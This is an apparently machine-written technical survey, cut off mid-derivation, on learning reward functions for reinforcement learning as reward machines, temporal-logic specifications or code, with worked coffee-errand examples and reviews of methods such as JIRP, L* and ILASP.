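# Learning reward functions as programs, reward machines or language-model-written code

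## Reward functions and three symbolic ways to write them

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that maximises the total reward. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that someone has to program this function, even for a robot that works in the real world.

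Designers usually decide which quantities a reward function uses, how it combines them and what it stores in memory, leaving at most some numerical settings for an algorithm to learn. A smaller line of research tries to learn this structure as well. Its methods search over finite automata, formulas of temporal logic (a formal language for statements about order in time) or programs, some of which language models write.

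The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives the reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

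where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. An optimal policy has the highest expected return that any policy can reach. The usual algorithm for training a policy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a neural network in small steps towards higher return.

The reward r(s, a, s′) is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the current step. A history-dependent reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. *DeepDFA* (2026) writes it as a function r : (S × A)* → ℝ, where the asterisk stands for sequences of any length. Markov rewards are the standard choice, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning over them directly is impractical. However, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by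 any Markov reward. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies do this, one per direction, and no Markov reward makes those four better than all the others.

### Why position is not enough

Suppose an office robot has the task "fetch coffee, bring it to the office, never step on a plant". Toro Icarte and colleagues use nearly the same task, with decorations in place of plants. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) sets the task on a 12 by 9 grid. The robot starts at (4,6), the coffee machine is one square to the left at (3,6), and the office is two squares below the start at (4,4). A successful walk goes left, right, down, down. It earns a reward of 1 on the last step and 0 before that, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9³ = 0.729.

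The same final step, from (4,5) into the office, should earn 1 if the agent has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, but a function of the current step cannot return both. Adding a bonus for entering the coffee square does not make fetching coffee first the best choice either. Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the office, which ends the episode, and b for entering the coffee square. Walking straight to the office returns 0.9, fetching coffee first returns b + 0.729, and shuttling forever between the start and the coffee machine returns b/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26b. The straight walk has the highest return if b is below 0.171, and the endless shuttle does if b is above 0.171. At exactly 0.171, all three tie.

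Choosing different reward values does not help. Let A be the discounted reward for the round trip to the coffee machine and B the discounted reward for the walk from the start to the office. The errand returns A + γ²B, which beats the straight walk only when A > (1 − γ²)B. The endless shuttle returns A/(1 − γ²), which exceeds the errand's return by γ²(A/(1 − γ²) − B). This difference is positive under the same condition, so any position-based reward that makes the first trip for coffee worthwhile also makes every later trip worthwhile. On some floor plans a designer could reward one particular route that passes the coffee machine on its way to the office, but that would encode the route and not the errand. The plant clause can be written as a Markov reward by penalizing certain squares.

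What the reward lacks is one bit of memory, and there are several ways to write that bit down.

### A machine, a formula and a program

All three notations below use atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about the current situation. The errand needs three: *coffee* (the agent is at the coffee machine), *office* and *plant*. After each step, a labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns a label, which is the set of propositions that hold. The sequence of labels from one episode is a trace. The successful walk produces the trace {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, where the first label belongs to the starting square.

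A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads labels, changes its internal state and pays out rewards. In the simpler of the two versions that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, it is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of propositions P. For the errand the parts are:

- P = {coffee, office, plant}
- U = {u₀, u₁}, the working states, with u₀ as the initial state
- F = {done, failed}, the terminal states, which end the episode
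- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which gives the next state for each state and label (2^P is the set of all possible labels)
- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward for each state and label

The two functions fit in one table.

| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | contains plant | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | contains coffee, no plant | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither coffee nor plant | u₀ | 0 |
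| u₁ (coffee fetched) | contains plant | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | contains office, no plant | done | 1 |
| u₁ | neither office nor plant | u₁ | 0 |

Definitions vary slightly from paper to paper. Parać and colleagues, like *RM-VLM* (2026), attach the reward to the pair of old and new machine states. They also name one accepting and one rejecting state where the table has *done* and *failed*. In every version, the reward depends on history given only the environment's state s, but it is Markov over pairs (s, u) of environment state and machine state. An ordinary training algorithm can therefore learn a policy π(a | s, u). For example, the policy may go left at (4,6) before getting the coffee and down at (4,6) afterward.

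The table also gives a learning algorithm information that the rewards alone would not. Suppose the agent wanders into the office without coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues replay that experience as if the machine had been in u₁, where the same step would have earned 1, so the agent learns the way to the office before it has ever fetched coffee.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) states the errand as a formula:

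F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give the operators their standard readings in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. Fφ means that φ holds now or at some later step, Gφ that it holds now and at every later step, Xφ that it holds at the next step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. The errand's formula therefore means that the agent is at the coffee machine at some step, is at the office at that step or a later one, and is never on a plant.

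An LTL formula is a yes-or-no criterion on whole trajectories, so it needs a further rule to yield a reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) uses a variant of LTL for finite traces and pairs each formula with a number, which the agent receives as reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula. If the errand's formula is paired with 1, the agent receives the reward at the moment of delivery, as it does with the reward machine. Standard LTL is about infinite sequences, so no finite trace can confirm "never on a plant". *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by giving each temporal operator a constant probability of expiring at every step, which works much like a discount factor.

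Littman and colleagues also suggest thinking of the reward function as a program, with the decision process as its input and the policy as its output. This report uses "reward program" more literally, to mean a reward function written as executable code. The reward function for the errand takes eight lines of Python.

```python
def reward(label, has_coffee):
    if "plant" in label:
        return 0, has_coffee, True
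    if has_coffee and "office" in label:
        return 1, has_coffee, True
    if "coffee" in label:
        has_coffee = True
    return 0, has_coffee, False
```

The function returns the reward, the updated memory variable and a flag that ends the episode. The variable `has_coffee` starts as `False` and replaces the machine's two working states. Here is the successful walk in all three notations.

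| Move | Square | Label | Machine state | Part of the formula still open | has_coffee | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4,6) | {} | u₀ | F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant | False | 0 |
| left | (3,6) | {coffee} | u₁ | F office ∧ G ¬plant | True | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | {} | u₁ | F office ∧ G ¬plant | True | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | {} | u₁ | F office ∧ G ¬plant | True | 0 |
| down | (4,4) | {office} | done | none, as the episode ends without a plant | True | 1 |

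The formula, reward machine and program agree on every trace this grid can produce, including this one, but they are not equivalent. If the office had a coffee machine inside it, a single step could yield the label {coffee, office}. Under the formula, the errand would be finished at that step, because "eventually" includes the present. The reward machine would move to u₁ and give no reward until the agent was at the office on a later step. The program would behave like the machine, but only because it tests for the office before coffee; reversing the tests would make it match the formula. Few people would notice this by comparing the three versions.

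The three notations also differ in which rewards they can express. A reward machine with a single state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on history, provided a finite set of regular expressions can classify the relevant histories. This covers loops, sequences and conditions. A reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a square, although Python code can do so with one integer variable. An LTL formula is only true or false, so a designer who wants to reward a quick delivery more than a slow one must use something else, such as discounting, to create the difference.

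### Adding hints without changing the task

A reward of 1 at the end of the errand and 0 before it defines the task exactly but gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to make the task easier to learn. Adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier is called reward shaping, and it can easily make the reward define the wrong task. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, which is the same failure as the endless coffee shuttle.

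Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids it. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and add to every transition the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(This F is unrelated to the "eventually" operator of LTL.) A policy is optimal after F is added if and only if it was optimal before. Shaping changes the best achievable return after taking action a in state s from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of additive shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

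In the coffee errand, the potential Φ can be defined on the machine states. With Φ(u₁) = 0.5, Φ = 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee gives an immediate reward of 0.45. Each step with the coffee in hand then gives −0.05, and the delivery gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The later penalties offset the early bonus, so the discounted shaping rewards over the four moves sum to zero and the return is still 0.729. Toro Icarte and colleagues choose Φ automatically by solving the reward machine as a small decision process and deriving the potential from its state values.

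### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour that is assumed to be good at maximising it, instead of having a person write the reward. The behaviour is usually a set of demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of someone or something performing the task. This is useful because many tasks are easier to show than to define. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where few people could write down how they trade off the different things they care about.

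Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some reasons for it. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and the demonstrations may not include situations where two rewards differ. Potential-based shaping is another source, since each choice of Φ yields a new reward with the same optimal policies. Recording more demonstrations does not remove the problem, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

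How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalize this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the thing one wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. For example, if the coffee demonstrations come from a building without plants, rewards with and without the plant clause produce the same data. They also produce the same policies for a robot that will work in that building, but they produce different policies if the robot moves to a building with plants.

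### Learning weights and learning forms

Most early inverse reinforcement learning fixed the form in advance. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

so that the hypothesis space, the set of rewards the method is able to return, consists of all lists of k numbers. Such a space is easy to move around in. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the reward, and an algorithm can keep adjusting in whichever direction improves the fit. Ng and Russell were able to reduce one version of the problem to a linear program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently.

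If the features describe only the agent's position, no weights will express the coffee errand. If someone adds the feature "has fetched coffee and is now at the office", a single weight is enough, but that person has then supplied the hard part by hand. Ng and colleagues did this in one of their shaping experiments, where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order on a grid. They enlarged the state to record which flags the agent already had.

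Learning the form means searching for that memory, and this search is discrete. Each entry in a reward machine's transition table names one state or another, and changing one entry can switch the reward from 1 to 0 for a whole family of traces, so there is no gradient to follow. With three propositions there are eight possible labels, so a machine with two working states has sixteen entries to fill. If each entry may point to either working state or to either of two terminal states, there are 4¹⁶ tables, about 4.3 billion, not counting the choice of reward values. A fourth proposition raises the count to 4³², about 18 billion billion. Many of these tables are duplicates under different names, but removing the duplicates still leaves far too many to list. Formulas and programs have no natural upper limit on length. Researchers therefore borrow methods from other fields. *Learning Reward Machines*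 (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) poses the task as a discrete optimisation problem, while Kasenberg and Scheutz use genetic programming to evolve formulas, scoring each on how well it explains the demonstrations and on how short it is.

Kasenberg and Scheutz object that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produces reward functions that are hard to explain and cannot represent complicated goals that unfold over time. Symbolic reward functions require a larger search, but they seem to address both problems. Six rows of a table can express what no weighting of positions could, and a person can read them. Preferring short formulas or small machines also helps guide the search through an enormous space.

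One concern is that a wrong form can be just as short and readable as the right one. The formula F(coffee ∧ F office) perfectly fits the demonstrations from the building without plants and is shorter than the correct formula, so a search that favors short formulas will choose it. A weighted sum with a plant feature would still list that feature, and its near-zero weight might make someone ask why. The formula omits the plant entirely, so it reads like a complete description of the errand. People disagree about whether structure does more to make the right form easier to find or to make a wrong one harder to notice.

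## The case for automata: learning reward machines from observed rewards

People originally wrote reward machines by hand. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Sheila McIlraith, Zhe Xu, Ufuk Topcu, Daniel Furelos-Blanco and others have since argued that an agent can learn one from its own experience, and that it should search among small automata. A small automaton holds the memory that a task needs and little else, and its states divide the task into stages that the agent can practise separately. Computer scientists have also studied for decades how to infer automata from examples, so some of the search methods come with proofs.

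In this research, the agent observes a label and a reward at every step, and the learner looks for a reward machine that fits the traces from each episode. A simulator or a person must therefore already be computing the reward. The learned machine gives the agent a compact description of a task it would otherwise know only as a sequence of rewards. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) address the harder case in which the learner observes neither rewards nor labels.

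Automata are expressive enough for almost any task of this kind. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* that for any reward that depends on the history of labels, some machine reproduces it, provided that episodes have a maximum length and the reward takes finitely many values. Finite automata cannot keep unbounded counts, but episodes of bounded length never require them. However, the proof gives every step of every possible trajectory its own state. The resulting machine is a lookup table with no stages to exploit, so any advantage of automata depends on the machine being small.

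Even with few states and propositions, there are many possible machines, as the count for the coffee errand showed. A machine with n states and k propositions has n^(n·2^k) possible transition tables, since each of the n·2^k entries can name any of the n states. For three states and two propositions, that is 531,441 tables, which a computer checking a million per second would finish in about half a second. For four states and three propositions, it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take the same computer more than 500,000 years. A learner therefore needs first a criterion for which machine to prefer, and then an efficient way to search.

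### Three criteria for a good machine

In *Learning Reward Machines* (2019, with a longer version in 2021), Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three criteria on a small example, the cookie domain. A blue, a green and an orange room open onto a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or the green room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and pressing the button again replaces any uneaten cookie with a new one. The agent sees only the room it is in, so the environment is partially observable, meaning that the agent gets an observation o that omits part of the state s. Seven propositions record which of the four spaces the agent is in, whether it can see a cookie, and whether it has just pressed the button or just eaten a cookie.

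One criterion, taken from research on inferring automata, is to choose the smallest machine that reproduces the observed rewards. In the cookie domain a single state is enough, since the machine can give 1 whenever "just ate a cookie" holds and 0 otherwise. This machine predicts every reward correctly but doesn't help the agent. From the hallway, the agent should go to the green room after finding the blue room empty and to the button after eating a cookie, but the observation and the machine state are the same in both cases.

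Another option is to choose the machine whose best policy earns the most reward. A three-state machine meets this criterion, in which the agent presses the button in the first state, checks the blue room in the second, and goes to the green room in the third. But ranking machines this way requires finding an optimal policy for every candidate, which Toro Icarte and colleagues think would take too much computation.

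By one criterion, the best reward machine stores whatever past information helps to predict the next observation. In the cookie domain, this machine has four states, which stand for "no cookie", "a cookie in one of the two rooms", "a cookie in the green room" and "a cookie in the blue room". If the agent presses the button and finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to the "a cookie in the green room" state before the agent has seen the cookie.

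All three machines give identical rewards, so the rewards alone are not enough to choose between them. The reason for preferring one form here is the agent's need for memory.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

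Here uₜ is the machine's state at step t, and the equation must hold for every trace that any policy could produce. An ordinary algorithm can then learn a policy over pairs of observation and machine state, and the best such policy is optimal for the whole environment. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, which are probability distributions over the environment's possible states given everything the agent has seen so far. But the proof uses a separate proposition for every pair of action and observation, so it does not guarantee a perfect machine for the few propositions a designer supplies.

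### Scoring machines and searching among them

Fitting a full predictive model for every candidate machine would again cost too much, especially if the observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead score how well a machine narrows down the next label. Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that ever come straight after label σ in the traces while the machine is in state u. The search looks for the machine that minimises

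Σ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|

where the sum runs over every step of every trace and the user sets a maximum number of states.

Ignoring steps on which the label stays the same, an agent in the hallway of the cookie domain can see five labels next: the orange room, or the blue or green room, each with or without a cookie. With a one-state machine, every such step adds log 5 to the objective. With the four-state machine, a step adds log 5 only between pressing the button and inspecting a room. At other times, the machine's state indicates whether there is a cookie and where, so only three labels are possible and the step adds log 3.

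Given unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit gets the best possible score. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an imperfect machine can also get that score. In their example, a button switches off a force that drags the agent downwards. Pressing it changes how likely each movement is but not which labels can follow which, so a machine that doesn't track the button can score just as well.

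The coffee errand would cause a similar problem. Fetching coffee does not change which labels can come next, so a machine that stores whether the agent has fetched it scores no better unless some proposition records that a reward has just arrived. The score does not include the rewards, which the method fills in afterwards by averaging what the agent received for each combination of machine state and label.

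The search starts from a random transition table and scores every table that differs from it in one entry. It moves to the best of these, repeats until no single change helps, and then restarts from another random table. With four states and three propositions, there are 32 entries with three alternatives each, so each round scores 96 of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible tables. Deleting consecutive repeats of a label speeds up the scoring, and in the cookie domain it shortens a million steps of experience to about 49,000.

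Toro Icarte and colleagues compared this local search with two exact solvers and with tabu search, a variant that avoids recently visited tables. They ran each on 120 problems with a ten-minute limit. The exact solvers, which can prove that a machine has the best score, did best on the smallest datasets, with a thousand steps of experience. Local search did better than they did as the data grew. Overall, it had the best or joint-best score on 85 problems, against 60 for the better of the exact solvers, even though it was a simple Python program competing with commercial software. However, local search gives no practical guarantee of finding the best machine. Enough random restarts would eventually find it, but Toro Icarte and colleagues do not expect this to happen in a space this large.

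The full system has the agent act at random for 200,000 steps, searches for a machine of up to ten states and trains a policy with it. If the agent then observes a label that should be impossible under the machine, the system adds the new trace and searches again. It adopts a new machine only if the score improves, and then replaces the old policy with one trained from scratch.

In the cookie domain this reached an optimal policy. In a second domain, where a symbol in one room tells the agent which symbol to visit in another, it came close. A third domain, with two locked doors and two keys in random places, was harder, and the best results there came from a version that trains a separate policy for each machine state and shares experience between them. Four deep-learning baselines, three with recurrent networks as memory and one given the last ten observations, beat random behaviour but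 made little progress in any of the three domains. The comparison favoured the baselines, since Toro Icarte and colleagues plotted the baselines' best runs against the new method's median run and also gave the baselines the labelling function's output. Still, all three domains are grids with three rooms and a hallway, and someone had chosen the propositions to suit them.

### Guessing a machine and waiting for a contradiction

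The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards is a poor choice in the cookie domain because the agent cannot see where the cookie is. An agent that sees the full state needs to remember only what the reward depends on, and any machine that reproduces the rewards keeps track of that. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) therefore use the smallest machine in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, JIRP, keeps a guess at the reward machine and trains a policy with it. When an episode's rewards differ from those the guess predicts, JIRP stores the episode's trace as a counterexample and replaces the guess with a smallest machine that agrees with every counterexample so far.

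Suppose, for example, that the task is the coffee errand without the plants, and the first guess is a machine that always gives a reward of 0. Eventually the agent delivers coffee by chance, producing the labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} and getting a reward of 1 at the end. The smallest machine that fits this trace has one state and gives 1 for any visit to the office. The agent now goes straight to the office, produces {}, {}, {office} and gets a reward of 0. No one-state machine fits both traces, so the next guess has two states.

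It may be the wrong two-state machine. For example, a reward machine that switches state on every blank label and gives 1 for reaching the office after an odd number of blanks fits both traces without using coffee. A walk that visits the coffee machine twice before the delivery rules out this reward machine, since that trace has four blanks and still earns 1. Preferring small machines did not exclude it, so the agent needed a further counterexample.

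JIRP can find a smallest consistent machine with a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values satisfying a set of logical constraints or shows that none exist. Starting with one state and adding one at a time, JIRP writes a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some machine of that size agrees with all the counterexamples. It stops at the first satisfiable formula and reads the machine's transition table from the solution. Deciding whether a consistent machine of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Xu and colleagues say the approach does not scale to large problems, despite progress in SAT solvers.

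The JIRP paper proves that the algorithm almost surely reaches an optimal policy in the limit if episodes last at least 2^(|M|+1)·(|A|+1) − 1 steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. The office world in the experiments has 9 × 12 = 108 positions, so a two-state machine would require episodes of about 2 × 10³³ steps, but the episodes used had 1,000. The experiments also replaced the SAT solver with a faster heuristic, which starts from a tree-shaped machine with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace and merges states as long as the result still fits the data. The machine it returns is consistent but not always the smallest, and the convergence proof does not cover the heuristic.

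JIRP nevertheless did well in experiments. In one test, a simulated car had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads. It received a reward of 1 only for reaching its destination without breaking these rules. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps. Two other methods were still earning almost nothing after two million steps. One was a hierarchical method, and the other was a baseline with an extra input recording which labels had already occurred. In the office world, JIRP needed 150,000 steps to find optimal policies, while the baselines had reached only 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000.

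In a typical run of the car experiment, the learned machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every label sequence that could occur on that map. The proof guarantees only this, so the two machines could in principle give different rewards on a different map.

### Queries and rules

JIRP relies on contradictions that turn up during learning, whereas the L* algorithm, which Angluin published in 1987, chooses its own queries. L* learns an automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher says whether the target automaton accepts a particular sequence. For an equivalence query, the teacher either confirms that a complete proposed automaton is correct or supplies a counterexample. L* needs at most n − 1 equivalence queries for an automaton with n states, and roughly |Σ|n² + n log c membership queries, where |Σ| is the number of symbols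 and c is the length of the longest counterexample. For a reward machine, each symbol is a label paired with a reward. Four machine states, three propositions and two reward values make 16 symbols and, after a technical conversion, five automaton states, so the leading term, |Σ|n², is 400.

A robot has no teacher to answer the queries, so in Xu and colleagues' algorithm, AFRAI-RL, the agent answers them by acting. To test a label sequence, the algorithm builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent produces the next label in the sequence, and trains a separate policy on it. If the agent has not produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the algorithm records a provisional "no" and corrects it if the sequence turns up later. The learner avoids the NP-complete problem, but the agent has to use some of its experience trying to produce sequences that may have nothing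 to do with earning reward.

In the office world, with ten runs per task, AFRAI-RL learned to visit four places in order in about 200,000 steps. JIRP with a SAT solver, the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, and PPO all failed to converge on this task. On a longer task, AFRAI-RL took about 4.0 million steps and JIRP 4.5 million. The paper's introduction calls AFRAI-RL's smallest advantage "88.8% faster", which looks like a mistake, since 4.0 million is 89% of 4.5 million and the saving is about 11%. The failure of Toro Icarte's method is weak evidence about its value in the partially observable settings it was built for, because in a fully visible grid, progress through the task need not affect which labels can come next.

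A third group of methods writes the machine as a set of logical rules. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the two tools they use, answer set programming and ILASP. In answer set programming, a person states a problem as rules and a solver returns the sets of facts that satisfy them. ILASP learns rules from examples. Given background knowledge and a list of candidate rules, it selects candidates that together account for every example. For a reward machine, one kind of candidate adds an edge between two states, and another requires a proposition to be true or false on that edge.

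The errand has two working states and two terminal states. With at most one edge from any state to another, there are 6 possible edges and 36 possible conditions, and the correct machine uses 4 of the edges and 6 of the conditions. A fourth proposition would add 12 possible conditions but would double the transition table from 16 entries to 32. An edge that requires "office" and "no plant" covers every label that meets those conditions, including labels the agent has never seen.

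Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, alternate between ILASP and reinforcement learning, much as JIRP does with its SAT solver. Their method guarantees an automaton with the fewest possible states and shrinks the search by breaking symmetries between equivalent automata. Agents that learned their automata earned about as much reward on average as agents given handwritten ones.

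The method needs less information than JIRP because it uses only whether each episode achieved the goal, not the reward at every step. But the agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal, so it acts at random until then, which could take very long on a task with many stages. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that an agent that has found one route may then produce only successful traces along that route, without the failures and partial attempts that reveal the machine's other states. The paper's method therefore adds traces generated from the current machine to those the agent collects.

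### Keeping the machine small

The case for automata is weakest when the agent may do the parts of a task in any order. If a robot has to visit two checkpoints and then a goal, an ordinary reward machine needs a state for each set of checkpoints already visited, four in all. Four checkpoints need 16 states and six need 64. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same exponential growth and proposes machines whose states include an agenda of the subtasks still to do.

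Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, keep the machine small by labelling its edges with first-order logic, which can refer to objects and their properties. A single edge can then require "all yellow checkpoints" or "any blue checkpoint". The machine keeps a buffer of everything the agent has observed since it entered the current state. The condition "all yellow checkpoints" becomes true once every yellow checkpoint has appeared in the buffer, and the buffer empties when the machine moves to another state. Ardon and colleagues add such conditions to ILASP's list of candidate rules and compare the result with the earlier ILASP method on a grid of coloured checkpoints. The times are for the solver run that found the correct machine.

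| Task | Ordinary reward machine | First-order reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except one, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, checkpoint 7, then the goal | no answer within 1 hour | 12.8 s |

In the second task, the two kinds of machine have the same number of states, and first-order logic offers almost no advantage. In the third task, the ordinary machine has two more states than the first-order one and twice as many edges, but the solver could not find it within the hour. The practical size limit for ordinary machines is therefore low, at least for this solver, since a person could draw this machine on a sheet of paper.

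The learned structure also transfers. Ardon and colleagues reused the machine from the first task, which had two yellow checkpoints, on tasks with four and six. They trained one policy per machine state, so they could retrain the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints and keep the policy for reaching the goal unchanged. Learning was much faster than from scratch. The transfer failed when they used a single policy for the whole machine.

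However, the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints still has to take into account which ones remain, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit per checkpoint to its input. With six checkpoints, the policy has to handle 64 combinations, although the solver no longer has to represent them as machine states.

All these methods rely on a person to supply the propositions and the labelling function that detects them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that finding suitable detectors could make their method hard to use, and that scoring every neighbouring machine may become impractical as the number of propositions grows. FORM needs a more detailed labelling function, which has to report individual objects and their colours. The choice of propositions also limits what a learned machine can express, whatever the search method.

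Observed rewards give some protection against a bad choice of propositions. Suppose that stepping on a plant cancelled the reward for coffee without ending the episode, and that nobody had included *plant* among the propositions. Two walks could then have the same labels but different rewards. A SAT solver would find no machine of any size consistent with both, so the designer would learn that something was missing. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues would average the two rewards and give no such warning. However, a detector that sometimes fails to detect the coffee machine can produce the same contradiction, and learning from noisy labels needs separate methods.

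## The case for logic: inferring a task specification from demonstrations

Learning a reward machine requires something that already computes rewards, or at least registers success, but often only a few demonstrations are available. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, Sanjit Seshia, Daniel Kasenberg, Matthias Scheutz, Ankit Shah and others argue that a learner should use them to infer a specification, a yes-or-no criterion on whole trajectories, instead of a numerical reward. Both specifications and reward machines can refer to the past. The argument specific to logic concerns combining two learned tasks.

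*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) treats a specification φ as a function that returns 1 for a trajectory that performs the task and 0 for any other. Taking the minimum of two such functions means "and", since it equals 1 only if both tasks succeed, and taking the maximum means "or". Numerical rewards for two tasks are usually combined by adding them, so the result depends on how large the numbers are.

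Suppose a robot has learned two reward functions from separate sets of demonstrations. Both give 10 for reaching a charger and subtract 1 per step. Reward A also subtracts 3 for touching lava, and reward B subtracts 3 for touching water. The straight route to the charger takes six steps and crosses one patch of lava and one of water. Going around either patch adds two steps.

| Route | Steps | Reward A | Reward B | Sum | "A and B" |
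|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through both | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Around the lava only | 8 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Around the water only | 8 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Around both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reward A alone sends the robot around the lava, and reward B alone sends it around the water, so each captures its own task. Their sum sends the robot through both, and the only route that does both tasks scores lowest. Adding the rewards doubled the penalty for each step, so a detour now lowers the total reward by 4, while entering lava or water still lowers it by only 3. If the lava and water penalties were 5, the summed reward would still send the robot around both. But demonstrations on this map cannot distinguish 5 from 3, because under each separate reward any penalty above 2 produces the same route.

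Even a single learned reward can fail when the surroundings change. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to learn a reward for recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the reward worked on the original grid. After they removed one charging tile, the route with the highest return went through the lava, even though the specification "recharge and never touch lava" means the same on both grids.

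A yes-or-no criterion cannot directly express "run as fast as possible", but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that a runner who only wants to win a race will still hurry if every extra step carries some risk of losing. When two tasks are joined by "and" but no trajectory can do both, every trajectory scores 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

### How demonstrations support a specification

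To infer φ, one needs to know how probable a demonstration would be if the demonstrator were attempting φ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues answer this with the principle of maximum entropy: among all probability distributions that fit the known facts, choose the one that assumes the least beyond them. The only known fact here is the probability p with which the demonstrator satisfies φ. The principle then makes the probability of a trajectory ξ proportional to

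w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ))

where w(ξ) is the probability that the environment responds to the actions in ξ as it did, and λ is a constant that makes the success rate equal p.

Since φ(ξ) is either 0 or 1, the exponential takes only two values. Successful trajectories therefore keep the proportions among themselves that they would have under random actions, and so do failed ones. If random actions satisfy φ with probability q, the total for the successful trajectories has to rise from q to p, which gives

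P(ξ | φ) = P_random(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ

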